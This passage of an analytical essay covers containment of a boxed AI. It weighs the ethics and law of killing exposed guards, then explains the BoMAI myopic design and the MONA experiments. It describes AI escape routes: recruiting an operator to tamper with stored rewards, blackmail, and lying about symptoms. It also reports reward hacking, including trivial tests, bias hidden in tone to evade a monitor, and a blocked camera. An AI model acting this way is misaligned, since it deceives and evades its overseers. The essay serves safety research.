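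The proposal depends on the chemists catching whatever is wrong with the report. An operator who had sided with the AI could write the report to suit it, and an honest one might copy out a harmful step without noticing. The chemists would also have read something the AI produced. If that is enough to justify killing the operator, it seems to justify killing the chemists too, and then whoever reads their notes at the factory. At some point the laboratory has to trust people to take in the AI's ideas safely. Once it trusts a chemist who has read the design, it needs a reason to think the operator is so much more dangerous that he has to die. He has spent far longer with the AI, but that is as good a reason to keep him away from other people as it is to kill him.

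A guard who stays in isolation, especially one who agreed to it beforehand, can't tell his friends anything, so killing him adds only the certainty that he will never get out. An isolated guard might escape after ten years, or a court might order his release. But if the laboratory planned to kill guards when they left, it would have to rely on guards who knew they would be killed even if they refused to release the AI.

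## Whether killing a guard could be justified

Most of the objections to the kill-on-exit rule so far have been practical. For example, the rule gives condemned guards a reason to side with the AI. But even if the rule worked, and a guard killed at the gate could cause no further harm, killing him might still be wrong because he may have done nothing except his job.

### One life against 8.3 billion

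The argument for the rule depends on p, the probability that the guard will cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths from sparing him equals the one death from killing him when p is about 1.2 in 10 billion. This threshold would be lower if the calculation included people who would otherwise be born later.

Most people think killing an innocent person is much worse than failing to save one, and a defender of this argument can agree. If killing is a million times worse, the threshold rises to about 1 in 8,300. A guard with the illustrative 3 percent risk used earlier would still be far above it, but a guard with a 1 in 100,000 risk would be below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes such arguments as lesser-evil justifications, which apply only when the good achieved is much greater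 than the harm. The victim keeps his right not to be killed, so many people think he or his family deserves compensation.

Some philosophers who take rights seriously accept that it may sometimes be justifiable to kill an innocent person. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) grants this even for a person who threatens nobody, if killing them is the only way to avert a disaster, but he adds that the killing would still wrong that person.

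Nobody can estimate p accurately enough for the argument. If all 240 guards whom the hypothetical laboratory exposes in ten years went home and did no harm, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk per guard was below about 1.2 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1.2 in 10 billion would take about 25 billion harmless departures, or about three for every person alive. If the laboratory must kill every guard it can't prove to be below the threshold, it will therefore have to kill all of them.

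The managers could estimate the risk indirectly. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone now alive will cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Divided evenly among 8.3 billion people, that is about 1.2 in a trillion each. A guard would reach the threshold if he were a hundred times as dangerous as the average person, which seems quite possible after three months with a very capable AI. But the same is probably true of many virologists and AI engineers, and hardly anyone thinks it would be right to kill them. The estimate also ignores the chance that the guard would prevent a catastrophe, perhaps by recognizing a mistake that another laboratory is about to make. With probabilities this small, it is hard to tell which chance is larger.

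By the same arithmetic, it could be wrong for the laboratory to run the AI at all. Suppose killing guards removes exit risk completely and takes 240 lives over ten years. The AI could still do harm through a gatekeeper, a faulty wall or a report. If the chance that it kills everyone in one of these ways is above 1 in 35 million, running it takes more lives on average than all the killings of guards. Managers who complain that nobody can prove a guard safe also can't prove that the chance is below this level.

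The managers could answer that the AI's work is worth some risk. A drug that saved a million people would balance a 1 in 8,300 chance of killing everyone. That position is consistent, but it rests on a reasoned estimate of how dangerous the AI is, so the managers should also make a reasoned estimate for the guard. The risk he poses might still be above the threshold, but they could no longer condemn him just because nobody had proved him safe.

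### Killing someone who is not to blame

Self-defense can be justified even when it takes more lives than it saves. If five murderers attack one person, she may kill all five. The laboratory might therefore argue that killing the guard would defend the public, and that this justification doesn't depend on exactly how many lives it would save. But the guard may be an innocent threat, a person who endangers others through no fault or choice of his own, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone may kill such a person.

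In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) thinks it can be permissible to kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of their own. In one example, you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You only have time to shift your awning, which would send him onto the road instead. Thomson thinks you may do this. She also thinks you may blow up a truck whose driver is trying to run you over because someone has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy.

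Thomson argues that you have a right that the falling man not kill you. He would violate it by landing on you, even though he isn't doing anything, so he has no right that you not kill him. A third party may defend you for the same reason. The laboratory would have to rely on this part of her argument, because it would be killing on behalf of other people. But when one life is at stake on each side, Thomson doesn't allow anyone to kill a bystander, who plays no part in the danger. For example, you may not escape a gunman by running across a narrow bridge if you would knock a man off it.

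McMahan mentions the objection that a falling man can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. One possible reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people, unlike boulders, have duties, and can fail in them without having any control over the failure. For example, someone who forgets a lunch he promised to attend has broken his promise. That seems right, but unlike the falling man, he could have prevented the failure by writing himself a reminder.

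Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, reached the opposite conclusion from Thomson. As Smith (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Refuting Otsukas MET*, Otsuka starts from the premise that it is wrong to kill a bystander to save your own life. He then argues that an innocent threat is morally equivalent to a bystander, since neither is responsible for the danger. So you may not kill an innocent threat either, and you would have to let the man land on you.

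Otsuka recognized that someone could run this argument backwards. If they are sure that you may shift the awning, and agree that the falling man is no different from a bystander, they could conclude that killing bystanders is sometimes permissible. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests that this objection is more pressing for some other attackers than for the drugged one Otsuka discussed. But few people would accept killing bystanders, so the reversal mainly gives them a reason to doubt that the falling man and a bystander are equivalent.

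On McMahan's own account, a person is liable to defensive killing if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and has no objective justification for what he is doing, even if he isn't to blame. Killing someone who is liable does not wrong him. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that driving puts others at a small risk. If a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb, the man is not liable, because he could not have foreseen the danger.

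This is a small difference on which to decide whether someone may be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a phone could be rigged, so the two men seem to differ only in how likely harm was. The pedestrian could also have foreseen that walking near a road is risky. McMahan admits that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight, but thinks it is enough to decide which of them should die when one of them must.

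### How this applies to a departing guard

Suppose the AI has persuaded a guard to build a copy of it outside. McMahan's account would probably make the guard liable once he started building, since he would be choosing to do something he knows is dangerous. He may be liable even if the AI deceived him. In Otsuka's example, a foreign dignitary sees a realistic hologram of a pistol in your hand as you reach out to greet her. She reasonably believes you are about to shoot her, so she draws her own gun. Otsuka considers her blameless but still morally responsible for threatening your life. A guard who has seen a convincing but false proof that the copy will be safe is in a similar position.

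Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like this minimally responsible threateners, and includes some who act under duress or with a cognitive impairment. If months of manipulation left the guard unable to think for himself, he might not be responsible at all. He would then resemble the drugged driver, whom Thomson would allow people to kill and Otsuka would not. It would be very hard to tell at the gate whether the AI had deceived a guard or had damaged his judgment this badly.

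A guard who walks out isn't killing anyone at that moment. Thomson says that if threatening to shoot would stop the truck, you must threaten rather than shoot. The police had about ten years to arrest A. Q. Khan before his stolen designs could yield a bomb. A guard who has to find money and computers would also need time. Killing him at once would be easier to defend if he could do the damage that evening, for instance by posting a short, deadly recipe online.

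The operator who takes home the AI's recipe for a blight spray does not know it is dangerous. If the spray were certain to kill people, Thomson might treat him like the falling man. McMahan would probably compare him to the man with the rigged phone, unless he used the recipe after the laboratory had warned him that the AI's advice might be harmful. But the laboratory would rarely have to decide who is right. If it knows what the recipe does, it can tell him, and he will throw the recipe away, because he only wanted to help his parents. If it doesn't know, it has no more grounds for killing him than for killing any other exposed guard.

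Most guards would be under suspicion only because they had read the AI's answers. Thomson explicitly leaves open what you may do when harm is merely probable. At a risk of 3 percent, the laboratory would kill about 97 harmless guards for every three dangerous ones, and at 1 in 100,000 it would kill 99,999 for each dangerous one. McMahan holds that people are liable to be killed only if they are actually causally responsible for a threat, and a harmless guard is not. On Thomson's view, a harmless guard seems to be a bystander.

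A reasonable mistake can excuse a killing without making it right. In McMahan's example, a man's car breaks down at night and he knocks at the nearest house, unaware that his identical twin, a murderer, has escaped from prison. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and attacks him with a knife. The resident has only seconds to decide, whereas the laboratory's managers would have years and would know in advance that they would probably kill many harmless people.

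The remaining argument for killing a guard who is only suspected is that his death is the lesser evil, which again raises the problem of estimating p. He would also still have his right to life, and might be entitled to defend himself. Some philosophers think a person who has done nothing to lose his rights may resist even a justified killing, while others think he may not if his death really is the lesser evil. If the guard may resist, the laboratory would be asking its outer guards to overpower someone who is doing nothing wrong.

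### Consent before the first shift

A volunteer might agree beforehand to be killed when the job ends. A surgeon does not wrong a patient who consents to an operation, and the laboratory might not wrong a guard who freely consented to being killed. But the laboratory would need to be very sure that her consent was free.

Countries that allow doctors to help patients die have a similar problem. The UN Human Rights Committee, in its General Comment No. 36, calls for safeguards to verify that a patient's decision is free, informed, explicit and unambiguous, and to protect patients from pressure. A guard's decision might be explicit but not free, informed or unambiguous. A commander could ask for volunteers in front of the guard's whole unit, or the laboratory could offer her children a million dollars. People often take dangerous jobs for money, but a mother who can't otherwise pay for her child's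 treatment may feel that she has no choice. A guard also can't know what three months with the AI will be like or how much she will want to live at the end.

Suppose the guard wants to live when the laboratory is due to kill her. A patient who has agreed to die can change her mind up to the last moment. If the guard can too, her earlier consent does little to justify killing her. If she can't, the laboratory will be killing someone who wants to live. A person who waives a right permits something it would otherwise forbid, and can usually withdraw that permission. Giving up the right for good is a much bigger step, so someone can believe that patients may waive their right to life without believing that anyone can give it up permanently.

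There is a serious argument for holding the guard to her promise, but it supports isolating her better than killing her. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be let go. The guard might likewise say that if she later asks to live, the laboratory should assume that the AI has manipulated her. But nearly everyone wants to live, so her plea is little evidence of manipulation. Odysseus's crew also untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A guard could similarly commit herself to staying in isolation, and the laboratory could still let her out if it found that she was harmless.

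Soldiers sometimes volunteer for missions from which few return, and many people admire them for it. But a commander who sends a soldier to blow up a bridge would be glad if he survived, whereas the kill-on-exit rule fails if a guard leaves and survives. Many people think it matters morally whether someone intends a death or merely expects it, but Thomson argues that a person's intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible.

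Even if she is right, the soldier has a chance of survival and can use his skill to improve it, and his own side doesn't kill him. A closer parallel would be an army that sent ten men to steal a secret and then shot everyone who returned, so that nobody could reveal it. People who admire the soldier at the bridge would probably be appalled by that army, even if all ten men had agreed to this in writing.

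### What the law allows

No court has ruled on killing the guard of a boxed AI, but courts have considered whether people may kill the innocent to save others. In July 1884, three English sailors and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, were adrift in an open boat. According to *R v Dudley and Stephens (1884) 14 QBD 273*, a summary of the case, they had gone seven days without food and five without water. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens agreed to draw straws to decide who should die, but the third man refused. Dudley and Stephens then killed Parker, who was close to death and had no family, and all three men fed on his body. They were rescued four days later.

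In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge and his fellow judges of the England and Wales High Court held that the killing was murder, although the jury had found that the men would probably have died without it. English law allowed a person to kill an attacker in self-defense but not to kill someone who threatened nobody. Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He feared that the person who stood to gain would make the decision, and noted that the men had chosen to kill the weakest. They could not know that the killing would help, since a ship might have come the next day or never. The men were sentenced to death but served only six months in prison.

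The laboratory's case differs from the sailors' because a guard might endanger others, which Parker did not, and because the killing would be meant to save billions of lives rather than three. But Coleridge's question is just as awkward for the managers, who would decide whether a killing was necessary and would benefit from keeping the project going. He left war out of the ruling, and he wrote that soldiers and ships' captains may have a duty to die for others. A government might try to apply this to guards in military service. But his examples were of people who sacrificed themselves, and he did not suggest that their superiors could kill them once the work was done.

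A German law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The German Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), partly because the federal government had no power to pass it. The court also held that shooting down a plane with innocent passengers aboard would violate their right to life and their human dignity. The state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. In a commentary, Lepsius read the ruling as definitely rejecting the idea that the state may weigh the lives of people in the plane against those of people in the target area.

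The court rejected several arguments that a laboratory might also use. One was that passengers, by boarding, consent to being shot down, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Taking a job near a boxed AI would hardly be better evidence of consent. Another was that the passengers would die anyway, which would also be true of a guard whose departure led to everyone's death. The judges were especially critical of the idea that passengers had become part of the weapon, which is much the same way the kill-on-exit rule treats the operator with the spray recipe. They also stressed that officials on the ground would often be acting only on suspicion about what was happening in the plane.

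In the court's view, the state could shoot down a plane that carried only attackers, because they had created the danger and could end it at any time by turning back. A guard who was building an unfriendly AI and refused to stop would be in a similar position. But under the kill-on-exit rule, he can't save himself by giving up his plan.

The judges did not decide whether a citizen might have a duty to sacrifice his life if nothing else could save the community from destruction, because the law did not deal with attacks aimed at destroying the state. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the state, so the best legal argument for the rule in Germany may rest on this undecided question. That argument is narrow, because the judges had in mind a sacrifice that was the only way to protect the community, and the laboratory would only suspect that a guard might one day do harm.

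Most countries have also joined the United Nations International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 6 prohibits arbitrary killing. Countries that keep the death penalty may use it only for the most serious crimes, after a final judgment by a competent court, and a guard commits no crime by finishing his contract. Article 4 lets governments suspend some obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not those in article 6.

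The treaty's right to life is not absolute, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that killing in self-defense need not be arbitrary. It adds that exceptional measures should have a basis in law and effective institutional safeguards. A secret rule at a private laboratory would have neither. A parliament could pass a law on killing guards and have judges review each case, but the judges would want evidence of what the particular guard had done or was about to do, and for most guards there would be none.

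### When the killers created the danger

If a guard is dangerous when he leaves, it is because the managers hired him to deal with an AI that they had chosen to run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan thinks that when several people are responsible for a threat and can't share the harm of stopping it, the most responsible person should bear that harm. Here that would be the managers, not the guard. Killing the managers wouldn't stop a dangerous guard, so this is no argument for killing them, but it is hard to claim that the guard should bear the harm that results from their decision.

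The managers may also have eliminated milder options. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man under attack has a stun gun and a pistol. He destroys the stun gun, then shoots his attacker dead because he has no other way to stop him. A laboratory that builds no place for guards to live in isolation, and then kills them because it can't keep them, has done something similar. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's earlier choices matter when the person he kills is not culpable, as most guards would not be. He thinks those choices make the killing harder to justify but don't always make it wrong.

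But the managers' fault doesn't weaken the claim to protection of people outside, most of whom had no say in building the AI. If a guard really were about to kill everyone, it would be strange to let him do it because his employer had been reckless.

The objection is also weaker if the AI already exists and nobody can safely shut it down. Suppose a government takes over the laboratory from a bankrupt company and finds that the AI controls the freezers and locks of the building's virus store. If the AI stops, the store will open, and engineers need three months to replace the controls. The officials did not create this danger and can't end it by refusing to take part. Thomson thinks that what you may do doesn't depend on whether a villain or a gust of wind sent the fat man over the cliff. The officials could similarly argue that what they may do doesn't depend on the company's role in creating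 the danger.

This is a good reason to keep the AI running for three months, but it doesn't mean anyone has to die. The officials could stop asking it for drug designs at once, so that operators had nothing more to read. Engineers could check the freezers with instruments the AI doesn't control. The guards exposed under the old owners are a harder problem, since nobody can undo what they have read. If the government can hold them somewhere safe, it doesn't need to kill them. The case for killing one of them would be strong if he broke out with a recipe that could kill millions within hours and meant to use it, and the police could not take him alive. They would then be shooting him because of what he was about to do, as they might any other armed attacker.

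## Making the AI indifferent to what happens after the guard leaves

An alternative to killing, searching or watching the guard is to build an AI that has no reason to use him. This is the purpose of the sealed room with explosives that Cohen and colleagues designed. It houses Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which tries to maximize its score while the operator is in the room and can't score anything once he opens the door. Nothing he does outside can affect its score, so it has nothing to gain by sending him out with a plan.

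A myopic, or short-sighted, agent is an AI that cares only about its score in the current episode, a bounded stretch of work after which the score is final.

Even if the design worked perfectly, some exit risk would remain. An operator might learn a dangerous method during ordinary work and take it elsewhere, as A. Q. Khan did. But the AI would no longer have a reason to teach the operator things for use after he left, or to quiz him until he had memorized them.

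### Rewards that stop when the door opens

BoMAI learns from rewards. In each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues worry that a capable AI of this kind would normally do best by seizing control of its own rewards and neutralizing anyone who might interfere. They therefore limit which rewards count. If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1, then at step j of episode i BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize

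V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)].

Here r(i, j) is the reward at step j, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The sum doesn't include rewards from episode i + 1.

When the operator chooses to leave, the computer enters a reward of zero for each remaining step before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

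Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 in each. Working to the end earns 8.0. If BoMAI instead persuades the operator after step three to leave and build it a bigger computer, it earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and nothing for the remaining seven steps. The bigger computer might be very useful in later episodes, but rewards from those episodes don't count, so BoMAI keeps working.

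An agent that also counted later episodes could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the operator would go out and rig the system so that every later step earned a full 1.0, and suppose n more episodes follow. Honest work earns 8 + 8n, and the plan earns 2.4 + 10n. The plan earns more once n reaches 3 (32.4 against 32). With a hundred later episodes, it would be worth trying even at a 3 percent chance of success, as long as failure meant losing only the reward from the seven missed steps.

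In this example, BoMAI has to give up reward to influence the operator's life outside. It could also plant an idea during the ten steps and let him leave on time, which might earn 8.0 as well. BoMAI would then be indifferent between planting the idea and not planting it, and its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. So it has no reason either to make the operator dangerous or to avoid doing so. If he asks for a blight spray for his parents' potatoes, BoMAI gains nothing by designing one that secretly does something else, or by checking that it doesn't.

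BoMAI gets zero reward after the operator leaves, which also gives it a reason to keep him in the room. In a comment on Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined an operator asking BoMAI whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If he asks after step three, a truthful yes would make him leave with BoMAI's total reward at 2.4, while a false no could keep him there and bring the total to 8.0. Cohen accepted that the design only suits tasks that an operator can score without leaving. Wei Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward whenever he liked, which would remove the incentive to keep him there.

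Unlike containment in the AI-box game, the design doesn't rely on the human's resolve, and Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". Even if the operator is gullible or comes to adore the AI, this doesn't give it a reason to pursue anything outside.

The hypothetical laboratory would have to change its routine to get this benefit. If an episode lasted a crew's whole three-month stay, nobody could send out a report until the end, because the chemists' reactions might affect the scores that operators gave later. One-afternoon episodes would be more practical, because the operators could score the answers, end the episode and then leave with a drug design.

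### The reward in the computer's memory

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The operator has given all the rewards for an episode by the time he leaves, but the computer still stores them, and somebody could change the stored numbers. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the paper, describes the rewards as set in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate".

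Whether this matters depends on what BoMAI takes its reward to be. BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It starts with an enormous set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from BoMAI's actions. It assigns each one a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable world-model and plans using only that one.

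A world-model can define the reward as the number the operator types or as the number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two kinds of model have made identical predictions, so BoMAI's experience gives it no reason to prefer either.

These models can lead to very different plans. With a stored-reward model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting some process after he leaves, such as hiring an engineer to break in and change the stored total from 2.4 to 10. This plan appears to earn 10 in the current episode, which is more than 8.0, so even a perfectly short-sighted AI would have a reason to recruit the operator.

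An early version of the design included an "amnesia antechamber", a room meant to make the operator forget. Cohen dropped it in February 2020, when he found a mathematical way to make BoMAI favor typed-reward models. But the antechamber might have reduced exit risk directly, since an operator who remembers nothing can't sell a method.

### A penalty on memory

The replacement restricts how world-models can compute their predictions. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, it can predict replies and rewards but has only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output predictions. BoMAI gives each world-model a starting probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, so world-models that use more memory during episodes start out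 less probable.

A typed-reward model only needs to track the sealed room during an episode. It can leave the rest of the world frozen until the episode ends, then compute what happened there. A stored-reward model has to predict what the engineer will do before it can output the reward, so it must use some of its ℓ cells to model part of the outside world.

Suppose a stored-reward model needs 20 more cells than a typed-reward model but is a thousand times more probable on other grounds, perhaps because its program is simpler. If β is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the stored-reward model is still over a hundred times more probable. If β is 0.5, the penalty is about one in a million, and the typed-reward model is about a thousand times more probable. The drawback of a very small β is that BoMAI will need a lot of evidence before it gives much weight to any detailed model of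 the room.

The argument needs stored-reward models to use more memory in every case that matters, and Cohen and colleagues can't prove this. They state it as the Space Requirements Assumption, which depends on two definitions. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that BoMAI's actions in the current episode can't affect by way of events outside the room. It is ε-accurate if, given how BoMAI actually behaves, the probabilities it assigns to future events are never more than ε from the true ones. Write μ for a perfectly accurate world-model and Space(ν) for the memory that a world-model ν uses during an episode. The assumption is that, for small enough ε,

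if ν is ε-accurate and not benign, then Space(ν) > Space(μ).

From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem. Let ν̂(i) be the world-model that BoMAI plans with in episode i. Then

lim(β→0) P[there is an i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for every i > i₀] = 1.

By choosing a small enough β, the designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI will eventually settle on benign world-models for good.

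The proof uses the fact that, as evidence accumulates, the world-model BoMAI plans with becomes and stays ε-accurate. If β is small enough, that world-model also very probably ends up using no more memory than μ. By the assumption, any ε-accurate world-model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ, so from then on BoMAI plans with a benign one.

Almost all the doubt is therefore about the assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that people had submitted to a public leaderboard for learning to play games and control simulated robots. Memory use rose with the size of the environment among programs that scored above the median. This mildly supports the idea that modeling a bigger system takes more memory, but the assumption covers every possible program, including ones that no human would write.

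A commenter on the early version objected that an accurate world-model has to simulate the operator's mind to predict how he will score an answer, and some of that work could also help predict what he will do when he gets home. Cohen replied that his argument would fail only if simulating the outside world was perfectly useful for predicting the episode, so that it added no extra work. His reply is plausible, but it is an intuition about programs nobody has examined.

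The 2021 version changes how Cohen and colleagues count memory. A Turing machine can also hold information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. The new measure is therefore Space = ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states. Without this change, a stored-reward model could have avoided the penalty by keeping its picture of the outside world in its states.

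### What "in the limit" leaves unprotected

The theorem gives no value for i₀. It might be the tenth episode or the ten billionth, and the operators would have no way to tell when they had passed it. Before then, BoMAI could plan with a world-model in which recruiting the operator would increase its reward. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running BoMAI and that the room blocks every channel.

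Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early episodes would be safe too. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. The mentor could end several episodes early, which would quickly teach BoMAI that rewards stop when the door opens. To form a dangerous plan, BoMAI would need detailed knowledge of the outside world, which it never observes directly. Cohen and colleagues expect it to take much longer to gain that knowledge.

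That seems reasonable for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but it doesn't fit today's language models well, because they learn from an enormous amount of text about the outside world before anyone gives them a task. On its first day in the room, such a model could already have a good idea of how to hire an engineer.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much a result about the limit is worth. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he argued that a false world-model loses probability each time it predicts wrongly, so it can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times. A proof about the limit could therefore do without any special treatment of memory. He thought safety in the limit was easier to achieve than Cohen suggested, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. That is a very large assumption for a boxed AI, since a single operator who leaves with a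 deadly recipe could cause irreversible harm.

Cohen answered that he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI learning from dangerous mistakes. In his approach, bad world-models should lose before BoMAI ever acts on them, because they start with a low probability. Christiano was not convinced that this would deal with other problems like the one about memory. They were discussing the version with the antechamber, but the same question arises for the memory penalty. Cohen couldn't think of another dangerous world-model that was likely to end up with the highest probability. He didn't put much weight on his failure to find one, because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

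### Manipulating the operator for a better score

Nothing in the design stops BoMAI from manipulating the operator while he is in the room. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, and these will be correct only to the extent that he can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider it dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. For example, if a drug design proves faulty, a team that understands the fault can go in and ask for the best argument against the next design, and each round should make the team harder to fool.

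In the online discussion, Wei Dai worried that BoMAI might talk the operator into a view of the world on which he ought to be very generous to it, and that he might then want to share this view with everyone he knows. Wei Dai thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to earn top marks if the episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen replied that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and that BoMAI would have no reason to help the operator learn how. Wei Dai was instead worried about bad ideas persuasive enough to spread widely and do lasting damage.

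Both have a point, but Cohen's reply seems stronger for most kinds of exit risk. An AI with the goal of getting the operator to build an unboxed copy of it would try to give him a conviction that lasted for years and the knowledge to act on it. BoMAI's influence only has to last until he types the reward. The influence would probably fade afterwards, as it did in the debate experiments, and BoMAI would have no reason to prevent that. An operator could still leave with a lasting and harmful belief, but only by accident.

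If the operators kept coming out hypnotized, Cohen planned to adjust the setup and try again, perhaps with a colleague watching each operator through a partition. Wei Dai objected that repeatedly patching the design would give BoMAI more chances to find a catastrophic form of manipulation by accident.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it maximum reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to prevent the damage after he complied. They reply that BoMAI can only act outside through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This works if he knows which of his actions would be harmful, but he might not know if BoMAI told him that the danger was in something he had already agreed to do.

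### Why build the box, and who would use it

Cohen argued that BoMAI lacks goals outside the room if and only if the room is secure. This was a reply to a critic in the discussion, who said that an AI needs no secure box if it doesn't want to escape, and doesn't need to be safe if it can't. If BoMAI could send a radio signal during step four, it might get someone outside to interfere with the rewards for steps five to ten, which count in the current episode. The walls are meant to keep the outside world from affecting the score before the episode ends.

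So the design still depends on good engineering, but BoMAI's room only has to stay sealed until the end of an episode, when the operator can leave. An ordinary box has to hold indefinitely, because the AI inside may gain from escaping at any time.

The bigger problem is that nobody can run BoMAI. Its set of world-models has to include the true one, so it would need to simulate the entire world, along with a vast number of alternatives. Planning would also take far too much computation. If BoMAI could print only 1,000 different messages, it would have 10^30 sequences to compare over ten steps, before considering the operator's replies. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" but compare it to minimax, a simple rule for playing games perfectly that is too slow to use in chess but that later programs such as AlphaZero built on. The theorem doesn't cover approximations, so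 anyone who builds a practical approximation of BoMAI will have to check that it is still safe.

A laboratory might also find such an AI disappointing. One commenter pointed out that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen agreed, though he expected manipulation to be fairly hard. Christiano worried in his comments that anyone relying on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Vinge had made a similar objection to built-in rules.

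### Short-sighted training in real models

Developers can't run BoMAI, but they can train a model to be short-sighted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method at Google DeepMind called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its makers would not want. They were most concerned about multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one. Getting an operator to tamper with future rewards would be a hack of this kind.

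Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase the sum

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to increase only

r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. BoMAI looks ahead to the end of the episode, but a MONA agent's training covers only one step. Any planning beyond that comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. What an operator does next week would be part of a later state.

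They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The version trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests.

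The loan experiment is more relevant to a boxed AI, because it involved a hidden message. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor almost never penalized. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but was more doubtful about an English applicant with identical finances.

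To check that nationality was driving the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

An operator who reads every word of a boxed AI's answers could easily miss a signal like this. But the experiment doesn't show that the monitor taught the model to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

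The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The cheating appeared as the researchers gradually lengthened the planning horizon.

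These tests were small. The language-model episodes had only two steps and involved no people, whereas an operator may deal with a boxed AI for months. The researchers also told the programming model to start as a bad programmer, so that there would be something to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned. Still, the tests show that removing later rewards from training can eliminate a hack that a monitor fails to catch.

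In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the overseer's approval on what happened next, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The hidden signals came back. The equivalent in a laboratory would be to wait for a drug trial and then reward the AI according to how the patients did. This would give the AI a reason to influence the trial, and the obvious way to do that would be through the operator who leaves. Operators would instead have to score a design by how good it looks to them before the trial, and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

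This also limits what the AI can achieve. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. For the same reason, such an agent might fail to find a drug that works in a way no chemist yet understands.

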